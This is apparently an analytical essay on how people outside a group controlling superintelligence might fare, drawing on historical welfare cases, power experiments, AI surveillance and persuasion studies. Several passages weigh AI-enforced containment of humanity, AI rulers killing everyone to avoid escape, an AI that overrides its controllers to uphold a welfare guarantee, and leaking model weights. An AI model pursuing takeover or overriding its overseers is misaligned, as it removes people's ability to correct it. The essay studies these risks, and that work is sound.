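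A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship can also lose a job, a home, schooling and health care. The government can therefore reduce total welfare provision by revoking people's citizenship, while keeping benefits generous for the remaining citizens. Those citizens notice no cut and have little reason to protest until they lose their own citizenship.

Kuwait's government says it is stripping people of citizenship to correct fraud, illegal dual nationality and what the interior minister calls "purchasing loyalties". Some of the files may well be fraudulent. But GCHR's *Citizens’ rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* quotes the minister as saying that naturalised Kuwaitis who live abroad and criticise prominent figures deserve to lose their citizenship. In May 2026 the state revoked the citizenship of exiled opponent Fawaz Al-Kathiri's 70-year-old father and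 several other relatives. Al-Kathiri says in GCHR's *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026) that they lost it only because they are related to him. If he is right, the government took away his family's comfort to put pressure on an opponent it couldn't reach.

Kayhan's *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of Prominent Shia Cleric, Five Activists* names other critics who lost their citizenship, but such cases can explain only a tiny part of so large a total. The dissolution of the Assembly probably explains more, because voters could no longer use it to punish a government for revoking their relatives' citizenship. The minister's phrase also suggests that earlier governments may have granted citizenship to win supporters, and a government without elections has much less use for those supporters.

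Both monarchies still depend on foreign workers, and on soldiers and police who have families among the citizens. Saudi Arabia's raises for officers in 2011 make sense only because officers could have refused to act. A group with an automated army would not need to pay officers to keep their loyalty.

### Chinese payments for people likely to cause trouble

Dibao is a Chinese programme that pays cash to households whose income falls below a local minimum. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan argues that local governments have partly turned it into a means of control. The USC US-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor* explains her idea of "seepage", in which one policy changes how officials carry out another. In this case, pressure to prevent unrest changed who received money meant for the poor.

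Officials direct payments to people they consider likely to cause trouble, such as released prisoners. The payments give recipients a reason to behave and officials a reason to keep in touch with them. Bitter Winter's *Welfare for Autocrats* mentions that Pan interviewed two recipients who belonged to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They were very frightened and wanted above all to avoid the government's attention. Payments that come with surveillance may help people buy food without making their lives very comfortable.

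Chinese officials also bargain with people who make small-scale challenges by offering them benefits, according to China Books Review's *Buying time*, though the country is better known for punishing such people. Meanwhile, many quiet poor people got nothing. The South China Morning Post cites a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which found that only 20% to 30% of entitled households received Dibao. Walker's office had likewise fed hostile tribes better than peaceful ones.

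Giving Dibao to targeted groups seems to create some of the trouble it is meant to prevent. In the chapter *Triggering Backlash*, Pan used social media posts to identify protests and found more protests about welfare in cities that gave more Dibao to these groups. Residents of those cities also trusted the government less. People whom officials had turned away were more likely to protest and bargain for Dibao. The protests stayed small, and unrest may partly cause the targeting, since officials in restless cities have more reason to target payments. A group controlling superintelligence could easily avoid this problem because it could afford to pay everybody.

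Rulers have often had to pay too many people because they couldn't tell who was dangerous. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance lets authoritarian governments identify those people, and so replace expensive universal benefits with repression aimed at a few. A group controlling superintelligence would have far better information than any Chinese city government, so it would have no security reason to continue universal benefits.

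### Whether provision shrinks with the threat

The Lakota case supports the first hypothesis best, because rations fell as a major war came to seem impossible and returned to the full amount when officials feared one again. Saudi benefits rose with the threat, and Chinese payments go disproportionately to people officials worry about. Kuwait also fits if the Assembly had been restraining the government, though the government's stated concern with fraud is another possible explanation.

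The Ottoman princes contradict the hypothesis. They were safest when nobody was trying to put them on the throne, and Selim was killed when he was most useful to the sultan's enemies.

The difference may be how hard it was for rulers to get rid of the people they feared. Officials who feared the Sioux in 1872 fed them, because fighting them would have taken years and enormous sums. A sultan who feared a prince had him killed, since a few men could do it in an afternoon. Being a threat gets people better treatment only if crushing them would be harder than providing for them.

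Controllers with an automated army would be closer to Mustafa IV than to Walker. If outsiders made themselves more threatening, they would be more likely to face tighter control or worse than to get better benefits. The illustrative model also suggested this for controllers with a little goodwill.

The same comparison gives some reason for hope when outsiders pose no threat. Congress saved a significant amount of money by cutting beef, whereas controllers would save almost nothing by cutting comfort, so even weak goodwill should be enough for them to keep providing it. But even rulers with no wish to save money can fail people through inattention, or by deciding that some of them were never entitled to help. A capable AI could make sure that every delivery arrived on time, provided the controllers told it to and included everyone.

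### Whether others can use comfortable captives

The princes are also the best evidence for the second hypothesis. Selim was dangerous even if he never plotted or escaped, because Alemdar Mustafa Pasha needed only to reach him alive to use him against Mustafa IV. Rebels had used Mustafa IV against Selim in the same way the year before.

The other cases offer much less support. Nobody outside the reservations tried to use the Lakota against the government, and the leaders of the Ghost Dance were Lakota themselves. The organisers of the Saudi protests were anonymous, which made ordinary people as well as the government nervous. Kuwait's rulers worry about critics abroad, but hardly any of the people who have lost citizenship could help an exile take power. In China, some of the protesters are angry because they were refused the payments.

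The princes were different because each had a claim to the throne, which a rebel couldn't get elsewhere. The average outsider would have nothing comparable. A controller who wanted to defeat the others would need command of the AI, and the support of a million comfortable outsiders would be a poor substitute.

A former controller would be much more like Selim. Suppose a group removes a member after a quarrel and lets that person retire in luxury. The former member knows how the system works, may still have friends in the group, and could regain command of the AI if one of them restored the old access. The remaining controllers might have more reason to fear this one person than the other eight billion, particularly if a friend attempted a rescue.

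## Whether the controllers' goodwill would last

Outsiders who threatened nobody would still depend on the controllers continuing to care about them. In the illustrative model, outsiders could do well even under very stingy controllers. They would be in much more danger from controllers who felt nothing for them, and worse off still under controllers who enjoyed humiliating people, since the controllers could be cruel as easily as they could be kind. The outsiders' treatment would therefore depend heavily on who the controllers are and how decades or centuries of unchallenged rule would change them.

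### The case that secure power improves people

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that the struggle for power corrupts people more than holding it does. This differs from the usual view that power itself corrupts. The essay suggests that a ruler whose power was completely secure would probably become a better person over time.

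The essay explains most past cruelty by insecurity, greed and ignorance. Many kings could expect torture or death if they lost the throne, so they attacked their rivals first. Their wealth had to come from other people's land or labour. Rulers were also ignorant because their officials told them what they wanted to hear. In the late 1950s, the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production. He slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and then killed himself. The essay suggests that under dictators such mismanagement, especially when it led to famine, killed far more people than malice did.

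A loyal superintelligence would keep its controllers safe, make them rich without taking anything from anyone, and tell them the truth when they asked. They would have a very long time to think, and would hear from people who called them tyrants. The essay predicts that most people in that position would come to want others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. This prediction assumes only that they start out wishing others more good than harm, which in the essay's view is true of nearly everyone, including most psychopaths. For the people most likely to gain control, the essay estimates a 1 to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome, with great uncertainty. It doesn't call those odds safe, and favors accepting them mainly on the grounds that wide access to strong AI would be even more dangerous.

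Its main historical example is the last period of Russian serfdom. Nobles exploited their serfs for income, and some of the worst abuse happened when a noble faced financial ruin, but sadism seems to have been rare. This account relies entirely on answers from AI models, so it is weak evidence about how rare sadism was.

A comment below the essay objects that someone who ruins another person's life for a small profit is evil, even if he wouldn't do it for nothing. The author replies that such people still usually have more empathy than sadism, and that the controllers would have no profit left to pursue.

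Both sides infer too much from exploitation. A noble who takes ten roubles from a hungry family cares less about the family's loss than about his own gain. He might care a tenth as much, a thousandth as much, or not at all. Which of these was true hardly mattered to his serfs, but it would matter greatly to people outside the group controlling superintelligence, because a thousandth would be enough to keep them comfortable and zero would not.

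Some motives for abuse would also remain even if the controllers no longer had any reason to be greedy. People who like being obeyed, admired or feared need other people for that, and wealth can't fully replace them. Abundance might even make these motives more important, because the controllers would have little else left to want.

### Leopold II and rulers who answer to nobody

As king of Belgium, Leopold II had to work with a parliament. During his reign he also ruled the Congo, alone, from 1885 to 1908, and his agents there forced people to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who resisted. The same man ruled both countries, so his character can't explain why he treated their people so differently. Pessimists conclude that how rulers treat people depends mostly on how much power those people have.

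Optimists reply that Leopold needed people's labour to get rubber, whereas the controllers wouldn't need anyone's labour. Pessimists point out that the United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them from their homes anyway, though it did want their land. These cases are good evidence that accountability restrains greedy rulers, but much weaker evidence of how rulers would behave if they answered to nobody and had nothing to gain.

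Leopold still counts against the view that security makes people kind. The Congolese couldn't threaten his life or his throne in Brussels, but that didn't make him gentler towards them. He also never visited the Congo. Controllers who knew outsiders mainly through statistics in reports might find them equally easy to ignore.

A controller who was physically safe might still worry about what others thought of him, as many safe people do today. He might want to silence mockery, or to shape schools and entertainment so that everyone admired him. This fear is milder than the fear of execution, and it might do some good, since the simplest way to be loved is to make people's lives better. But if he could make people love him through propaganda or drugs, he wouldn't need to improve their lives.

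Comfort might also prevent the moral growth that optimists expect. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, but a controller could fix or escape every problem without learning anything from it. If a three-year-old had an AI that granted every wish and a mind that matured only on request, it would be hard to be confident that the child would ever ask to mature or would become a good adult.

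Having unlimited time wouldn't necessarily make a controller wiser. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of seriously setting out to become wiser, and a 2% chance of doing something that ends any wish to, such as having the AI make him permanently content with himself. The second will happen first about two times in three, however long he lives. Optimists can reply that he doesn't need to become wiser, because a person with ordinary values could tell the AI to make life better for everyone and leave the details to it.

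### Flattering AI and competing controllers

Rulers have often surrounded themselves with people who agree with them, and controllers would choose what their AI was like. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that a superintelligence would not flatter anyone by accident, because making good plans requires it to tell truth from wishful thinking. A controller would therefore have to ask for flattery, and would remember having asked. But the essay acknowledges in a footnote that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that controllers might order their AI to flatter them for the same reason. This could also happen gradually, since someone who tells an assistant to be more constructive, and later to drop a tiresome subject, may never notice that he has stopped hearing criticism.

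Even a truthful AI would have to choose which truths to mention. One AI might keep pointing out contradictions in a controller's moral views, while another might recommend Christianity, Confucianism or a new ideology that suited him perfectly. The conclusions he reached would therefore depend partly on who had trained the AI.

All this assumes that the controllers are united. If they competed with one another, those who spent resources on outsiders might fall behind those who didn't, until only the least generous remained.

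To estimate how strong this pressure would be, suppose one rival reinvests everything it produces, while the other spends 1% on outsiders and reinvests the rest. If output doubles every four months, as in the fast case above, the stingy rival's output doubles 30 times in ten years and the kind one's 29.7 times. The stingy rival ends up about 23% richer, which could decide a close war. But keeping eight billion people comfortable takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, which becomes a smaller share of the economy as it grows. If the kind rival instead spends a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of its starting output, it ends up only about 1% poorer than the stingy one, however long they both grow.

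Competition among the controllers would be most dangerous for outsiders early on, while keeping them comfortable still took a noticeable share of output and the controllers were fighting over who would win. It could become dangerous again if growth stopped and they began competing for a fixed supply of land and sunlight.

### What kind of person ends up in control

The controllers would probably not be a random sample of humanity. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that people willing to seize power for themselves and a small group are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathic callousness). He describes the piece as a rough research note and gives no data on how strong this tendency is.

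Suppose one person in a hundred is so callous or sadistic that outsiders would suffer badly under their rule. If such people are ten times as likely as others to end up in control, the chance that a given controller is one of them rises from 1% to about 9%. If they are 30 times as likely, it rises to 23%. The essay's estimate of 1 to 10% therefore holds only if selection for such people is fairly mild.

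Davidson also thinks that callous people often behave badly because it gets them something. A world leader with amazing technology would have less reason to push people around, and might behave better once their power was secure. This reasoning applies to people who are ruthless in pursuit of a goal, but very little to people who want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and Davidson worries about them too.

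Davidson suggests that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on what they want for the distant future. If so, the controlling group would exclude the many kind people who would never break the law, but it might include kind people who were sure they knew best. Outsiders could expect generous welfare from such controllers, but also pressure to adopt the controllers' religion or idea of a healthy family.

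Some people might gain control without seizing it, because they happen to be running the right company or government when superintelligence is developed. People also often rise because others trust them. Selection for ruthlessness would be weaker in these cases, although voters and boards can mistake charm for kindness.

The size of the group matters as well. If five controllers each have an independent 9% chance of being dangerously callous, and they decide everything by majority, the chance that callous members outvote the rest is under 1%. If each rules a separate territory instead, there is a 38% chance that at least one territory has a callous ruler. Outsiders would be much safer under a group that decided by majority than under one that had divided up the world. Real groups would do worse than this because people tend to recruit others like themselves.

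### Experiments on power and selfishness

Psychologists have studied whether power changes people or merely attracts those likely to abuse it. To test this, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, randomly assigned people real power over money.

Their first study involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of them as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide points, worth real money, with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A generous option took 10 points from the leader and gave followers more. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a fourth, very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

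In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the game at another European university, analysed the choices of 149 leaders and confirmed only half of the original result.

| Leader's situation | Chose a selfish option, Bendahan and colleagues (model estimate) | Chose a selfish option, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
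| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders were more selfish when they had the fourth option. Having more followers made a difference only in the first. Leaders in the second experiment answered questions about moral dilemmas before making their choice, which may have affected the results. The effect of the fourth option in that experiment is also rather fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their groups were too small to keep them anonymous.

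The second study by Bendahan and colleagues tested whether leaders would break their own rules. Before learning their roles, students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The researchers told everyone this result, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 of them received two more followers and, later, the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those with little power never acted selfishly after that point, compared with 19% of those with more power. Honest people started out less selfish, but gaining power affected them too.

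Here too, the temptation seems to have mattered more than the number of followers. Leaders' behaviour changed only slightly when they received extra followers, and the change was not quite statistically significant. It changed sharply when the very selfish option appeared. That option tripled what they could gain by being selfish, so the result may reflect people giving in to a larger temptation as much as power corrupting them.

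In both experiments, kindness required more than a small sacrifice from leaders. A leader who takes 50 points while followers lose 60 could still care about their points four-fifths as much as about his own. The argument that controllers would be kind when it takes little sacrifice requires far less concern than that. In the replication, 38% of leaders gave up 10 points so that each follower could have 20 more. These students would probably be quite generous controllers if they behaved the same way over centuries of rule, but a few minutes in a laboratory are poor evidence that they would.

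The wider research is just as mixed. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant average effect on how helpful people were. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records a failed attempt to replicate the well-known older finding that power makes people worse at seeing others' points of view. In two of the preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common methods of making people feel powerful failed to do so, which limits what those studies can tell us about power.

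Other results favour the optimists. According to *The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010), most leaders served their group's goals, but those with a strong desire to dominate withheld information and excluded skilled members to protect their own power when their position was insecure. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to risk their reputation to help others. A meta-analysis covered in PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* found a small positive correlation (0.065) between social class and helpfulness, so class explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in helpfulness.

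Insecurity probably makes some leaders worse, and the evidence that power itself corrupts is weaker than the proverb suggests. But people in experiments always have somebody above them, and their power ends when the experiment does, so the results may not apply to a group controlling superintelligence.

### How long revocable kindness would last

Even if the first controllers were kind, outsiders would need that kindness to continue every year afterward. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that the controllers would withdraw their support, the chance of it lasting 1,000 years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For an even chance of it lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.007%, or one in 14,000.

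| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Still provided after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

Succession alone could account for a risk of about 0.1% a year, if a new controller took over every 30 years and 3% of them wanted to stop providing for outsiders. Better medicine might reduce the number of successions by letting the first controllers live for centuries. But death has also ended many bad reigns. The Soviet government began releasing prisoners within weeks of Stalin's death, and a Stalin who never aged might never have released them.

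A controller who stayed in power could also change his mind about outsiders. Few people hold exactly the views they held thirty years ago, and no one knows how far a person's views would drift over three hundred. He might come to see outsiders as parasites, particularly if they were ungrateful. Europeans who had largely stopped enslaving other Christians found reasons to enslave Africans once plantations made it profitable, which suggests that people's beliefs can change to suit their interests. Optimists have a good reply, that abandoning outsiders would save controllers almost nothing, but controllers might still abandon them out of pride or because of a new religion.

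Controllers might also come to favour newly created beings over outsiders. A controller could design companions who were wittier, more beautiful and more grateful than any ordinary person, and gradually lose interest in everyone else. Even a very moral controller might decide that Earth's resources should go to artificial minds, because they could enjoy life more than humans do while using less energy.

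Provision could also fade without anyone deciding to end it, as it partly did when Congress was slow to fund the Lakota's rations. The population could also shrink without anyone intending it. If comfortable but purposeless people had one child per couple, their numbers would halve each generation, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Well-meaning controllers might speed up this decline by offering unhappy people pleasures that left them uninterested in having families.

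The table may be too pessimistic for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows the true yearly risk. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. Comfort would then have about a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because it would almost certainly last if the lower figure were the true one. A steady risk of 0.5%, roughly the average of the two, would leave less than a 1% chance. A century of good treatment would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 73%.

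The second reason is that controllers who withdrew comfort might later restore it. If they had a 0.1% chance of withdrawing it each year and, once it was withdrawn, a 2% chance of restoring it each year, outsiders would be comfortable about 95% of the time. The bad periods would still last 50 years on average, which is most of a lifetime. And the controllers couldn't restore comfort if they had let the outsiders die.

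### Whether controllers could bind themselves

Controllers who meant well might worry about these risks too. They could order their AI to keep outsiders comfortable forever and to refuse any later order to stop. This would protect outsiders from the controllers' successors, and from the controllers themselves if they changed their minds.

The controllers could accept such a guarantee much more easily than sharing power, because it wouldn't give outsiders weapons, votes or strong AI. Suppose it raised from 37% to 90% the chance that outsiders would stay comfortable for the whole period the controllers cared about. With the illustrative model's starting values, this would be worth about 0.005 to the controllers, so they would accept the guarantee if it added less than half a percentage point to their risk of losing control. That is more than twice the added risk they would accept to give outsiders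 power.

The controllers might also have a selfish reason to guarantee good treatment for everyone. Any of them could lose a quarrel with the others and become an outsider. A guarantee that covered everyone would protect the losers, so each controller might want one even without caring about the other eight billion people. It might also make quarrels less vicious, since losing would no longer be a disaster.

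Controllers who regretted the guarantee could try to get around it by retraining the AI or building a new one that had never received the order. To stop them, the AI would have to watch what they built and be able to defeat them. The controllers would then lose the final say, as with the AI sheriff described earlier, and an AI that could disobey them about welfare might also disobey them about something else.

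If the controllers guaranteed everyone else's comfort, they would also lose the useful threat of taking it away from anyone who causes trouble, since a real guarantee would have to cover troublemakers too. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* predicts that secure rulers would avoid committing themselves to any fixed future because doing so means giving up freedom. If that is right, they would be equally unlikely to lock in cruelty or kindness.

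A permanent guarantee could also make mistakes permanent. The AI would have to decide what comfort meant in a world that nobody today can imagine. A guarantee of food and housing would do little for people whose main problem was loneliness. The controllers would also have to say whom the guarantee covered. If it covered only citizens, and the controllers could still decide who was a citizen, they could exclude people, as Kuwait has, without breaking it. A safer guarantee would cover every living human and all their descendants, and leave nobody with the authority to make exceptions.

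Weaker rules might be more acceptable. If any one of five controllers could cut outsiders off, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the outsiders' comfort would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If all five had to agree, the main danger would be an event that turned them all against outsiders at once, such as a terrorist attack. If such an event happened once every 10,000 years on average, that comfort would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A ten-year delay before any cutoff took effect would add some protection against anger, but not against a lasting change in the controllers' attitude. A united group could still repeal these rules, so the rules would work only as long as at least one member wanted to keep them.

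A guarantee would protect outsiders even if they didn't believe in it, unlike the promises in Fearon's account of war, which fail because the other side can't rely on them. Controllers who wanted something in return, such as an end to sabotage, would have to let outsiders verify the guarantee. They would have most reason to do so before their control was secure, while they still needed engineers, soldiers and voters to cooperate. Afterwards they could offer a guarantee only out of goodwill, so those with the least goodwill would be the least likely to offer one.

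## Whether outsiders would stay powerless

Rulers have fallen to revolts, split into rival factions and occasionally given up power willingly. Any of these could end a system that kept outsiders comfortable but powerless, unless the outsiders became so contented that hardly anyone wanted it to end.

### Revolt under surveillance

Chinese police have bought facial-recognition systems since at least 2013, so researchers can check whether AI prevents protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

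Police buy more AI where there is unrest, so comparing places with more and less police AI would be misleading. After unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), the local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police don't control. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, thunder, rain and other weather conditions in a particular place helped predict whether unrest would also break out in that place.

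Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect calmer places buying more technology.

The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and two of its four versions just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. News reports may also miss protests that officials kept quiet. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their model implies that about half the weather's effect remained even in places with two standard deviations more police AI than average. The systems of the 2010s seem to have made unrest rarer without coming close to ending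 it.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Over time, a crowd might face fewer officers who could refuse to attack it. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, so the protests indirectly helped to pay for better tools of control.

Controllers could go much further by assigning an AI to watch each person constantly. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a regime that does this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, constant surveillance would cost $87,600 a year for each person, or about $700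 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year.

But the donors in the cheap-kindness calculation owned $400 quadrillion, so they would spend less than 0.2% of their fortune each year. Computing has also become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and a single 300-fold fall would cut the cost of watching someone for a year to $292.

The controllers might not need to watch everyone closely. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant regime would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It could probably let people believe what they liked, because its AI would stay loyal whatever the public thought. If so, the controllers could allow the newspapers, parties and mass meetings that autocrats restrict today. Outsiders would be free to organise but would have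 no obvious way to win. The main uncertainty raised in the paper is hacking, since a flaw in one highly centralised system could cause trouble everywhere at once.

### How long containment could last

The debate over how long a ruler could contain humans has mostly concerned AI rulers, but much of it applies to human rulers too.

On the optimistic view, containing outsiders would be easy. Each person would have many tiny, superintelligent police drones that could observe and restrain any physical action, and every computer and robot would have built-in controls. People could otherwise live as they liked, in great luxury, and all of this would use only a tiny part of the solar system's resources.

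Sceptics reply that the drones would have to succeed for an extremely long time. The Sun will last about another five billion years, and by some estimates life could survive in the universe for up to 10³⁶ years. A mathematical genius might work out in their head how to build an AI, share the idea, and find a place to run it that the drones had overlooked. Parents might also find ways to have children far cleverer than anyone alive today. Rulers who expected this might decide that killing everyone now would be easier than guarding them forever.

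To have an even chance of containing everyone for five billion years, the group would have to keep the yearly risk of an escape below about one in seven billion. For an even chance over a thousand years, a yearly risk of about one in 1,400 would be low enough.

Outsiders who escaped would also still be far from winning. Suppose they secretly started an AI with a trillionth of the controllers' computing power. It would need 40 doublings to catch up, which would take more than 13 years at one doubling every four months, even if the controllers stopped growing. The outsiders would also have to hide the project until it was as large as the controllers' own. If the controllers grew at the same rate, the AI would never catch up. The outsiders would do better to hijack the controllers' machines or build a weapon, since a small group might manage either.

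Human controllers could police outsiders as easily as AI rulers could, if their AI obeyed them. The argument for killing everyone is weaker for human controllers, because few humans plan for billions of years. A controller who cared mainly about the next few centuries could accept a much higher yearly risk of outsiders escaping.

Outsiders could befriend, deceive or blackmail a human controller, which would probably be easier than outwitting the group's drones. A sensible resistance movement would therefore concentrate on the few people who could order the drones to stand down.

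### Whether comfort makes people obedient

If comfortable people lost interest in politics, the controllers would have much less policing to do. An experiment in Uganda suggests comfortable people may stay interested. The government invited groups of young people to propose small businesses, such as tailoring or carpentry workshops, and in 2008 it awarded grants by lottery to 265 of 535 eligible groups. Each member's share averaged $382, about a year's income. Four years later, members of the winning groups worked 17% more hours and earned 38% more than members of the losing groups.

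In *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017) found that about 16% of the winners reported voting for the opposition in the 2011 election, compared with 12% of the losers. The share who had joined efforts to elect the opposition rose from about 4% to 7%. Turnout and approval of President Museveni hardly changed. The researchers had expected the winners to reward Museveni, who had ruled for decades.

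The researchers suggest that money made people independent. Uganda's ruling party controls most of the jobs, contracts and election-time cash that politicians hand out, so opposing it openly is risky for a poor person. It is less risky for someone with a trade and tools that the government can't take back. This would explain why people's actions changed more than their opinions. Higher income also statistically accounts for about a quarter of the increase in opposition support. But the winners reported more contact with powerful patrons, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

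These results rely on what people told interviewers, and the losers may have hidden their opposition because they still hoped for a grant. Political behaviour also wasn't one of the main outcomes the researchers had planned to test. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, the fall in the president's vote was no longer statistically significant, and the overall rise in opposition support narrowly missed the usual threshold. Blattman and colleagues, who published the study in 2018, described the increase as slight.

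Studies elsewhere have often found the opposite. In Uruguay, families who received government payments were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government. Researchers also found that payments increased support for governments in Colombia and Romania, but a similar result from Mexico is disputed.

Many programmes of this kind make regular payments, whereas the Ugandan grant came once and nobody could revoke it. Perhaps people who could lose a monthly payment feel less free to do as they please than people who already have a lump sum. These countries differ in too many other ways for us to be sure. If this guess is right, controllers would have another reason to prefer a basic income over giving people property. The Ugandans also had an opposition party to vote for, which outsiders might not have.

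### Whether AI could talk outsiders into acceptance

Controllers could also try to convince outsiders that the arrangement was fair. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. They shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also more persuasive than elite competitive debaters.

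Controllers could also have everyday AI assistants nudge people without telling them. That might work less well, because an assistant that hides its purpose can't make its full case, and people who noticed might stop trusting it.

Controllers might therefore do better to argue their case openly. They could say, perhaps with some truth, that everyone was rich and safe, and that wide access to strong AI might let somebody start a plague.

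The people the canvassers and the AI tried to persuade could hear the other side elsewhere, whereas outsiders might have only the controllers' AI to ask, from childhood onward. That could make persuasion far more effective. But changing someone's mind about one issue is probably much easier than getting them to accept having no say in anything.

Persuasion would also work better against mass protests than against conspiracies. Even if it won over 99% of outsiders, 80 million would still be opposed. Controllers would have to keep watching for the few who might build a weapon or bribe somebody close to the group.

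### Splits among the controllers

Outsiders might also gain power because the controllers disagree. Acemoglu and Robinson think that Western elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, but Lizzeri and Persico's explanation requires no threat from people without the vote. In their model, politicians compete for the votes of a small elite. They can spend public money on favours for particular voters or on things that benefit everybody, such as sewers. Favours win elections because politicians can aim them at swing voters. Other members of the elite lose out, and if they are the majority, they will vote to extend the franchise.

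Suppose the elite has 100 voters, of whom 80 always support the same party and 20 might switch. A politician with a budget of 100 can either give each swing voter 5 or build a sewer worth 1.5 to every resident. The swing voters prefer the 5, so nobody builds the sewer. If 900 more people get the vote and a fifth of them are also swing voters, the same budget would give each swing voter only 0.5, so the politician who promises the sewer wins. The 80 loyal voters in the elite, who got nothing before, now get the sewer, so they have a selfish reason to support extending the vote.

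British cities needed sewers. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29, and epidemics that began in the poor east end of London spread to the rich west. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewerage, clean water and better roads. Welfare spending fell from 2% of the economy in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This pattern fits a demand for public works better than an attempt to buy off the poor, though Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may also have played a part.

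Controllers would have much less use for new voters. Their AI could build any public works they wanted, such as sewers, and a handful of people can bargain directly instead of competing for votes. But a controller who kept losing arguments might still want to change who decides. Britain's voting reforms, for example, shifted policy towards what the commercial and urban classes wanted, at the expense of landowners. If most of the group planned to give Earth's resources to artificial minds, a controller who disagreed would gain eight billion likely allies by giving humans a vote, though he would first have to persuade the majority to let newcomers overrule it.

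If the quarrel became violent, arming outsiders would rarely help a faction win. The faction could have used any AI it gave them, and people used to a comfortable life would add little to an automated army. Outsiders would also have good reason to distrust a promise of power after the victory, when the faction would no longer need them, so they should insist on getting the AI before they joined the fight.

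Outsiders would matter more if the AI's instructions gave them a role. If two factions had equal authority over it and its rules required a public vote to settle any deadlock, both would have to seek the public's support. A removed controller who still had a claim to command might also be valuable to a faction, much as captive princes were to Ottoman rebels.

A faction about to lose might have a different reason to arm outsiders. If a controller expects his rivals to kill him, he loses nothing by publishing the AI's weights for anyone to copy. He may prefer a world where everyone has some power to one where his enemies have all of it. He could also threaten to publish the weights to get better terms from his rivals.

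Publishing the AI's weights could end the monopoly within days, but it would also give the AI to anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. The controllers could guard against this by requiring several of them to approve any copy. If the weights leaked anyway, outsiders would still need a great many computers to run the AI. Treating defeated controllers well would also help, since someone who expected a comfortable retirement would have less reason to publish the weights.

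### Giving up power without a fight

The controllers might share power simply because they had stopped being afraid. In the illustrative model, they refused as long as sharing added more than 0.2 percentage points to their risk of losing control. If the added risk started at 10 percentage points and better defences halved it every 50 years, it would fall below 0.2 percentage points after about 280 years. With ten times as much goodwill, the controllers would accept an added risk of 2 percentage points, and the risk would fall to that level after about 116 years.

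We don't know whether defences would improve that steadily, or at all. The controllers would also have to keep reconsidering whether to share power. They would always have some reason to wait, because they could share it later but might never get it back once they had. People who had defended their rule for two centuries might also find it hard to admit that it was no longer necessary.

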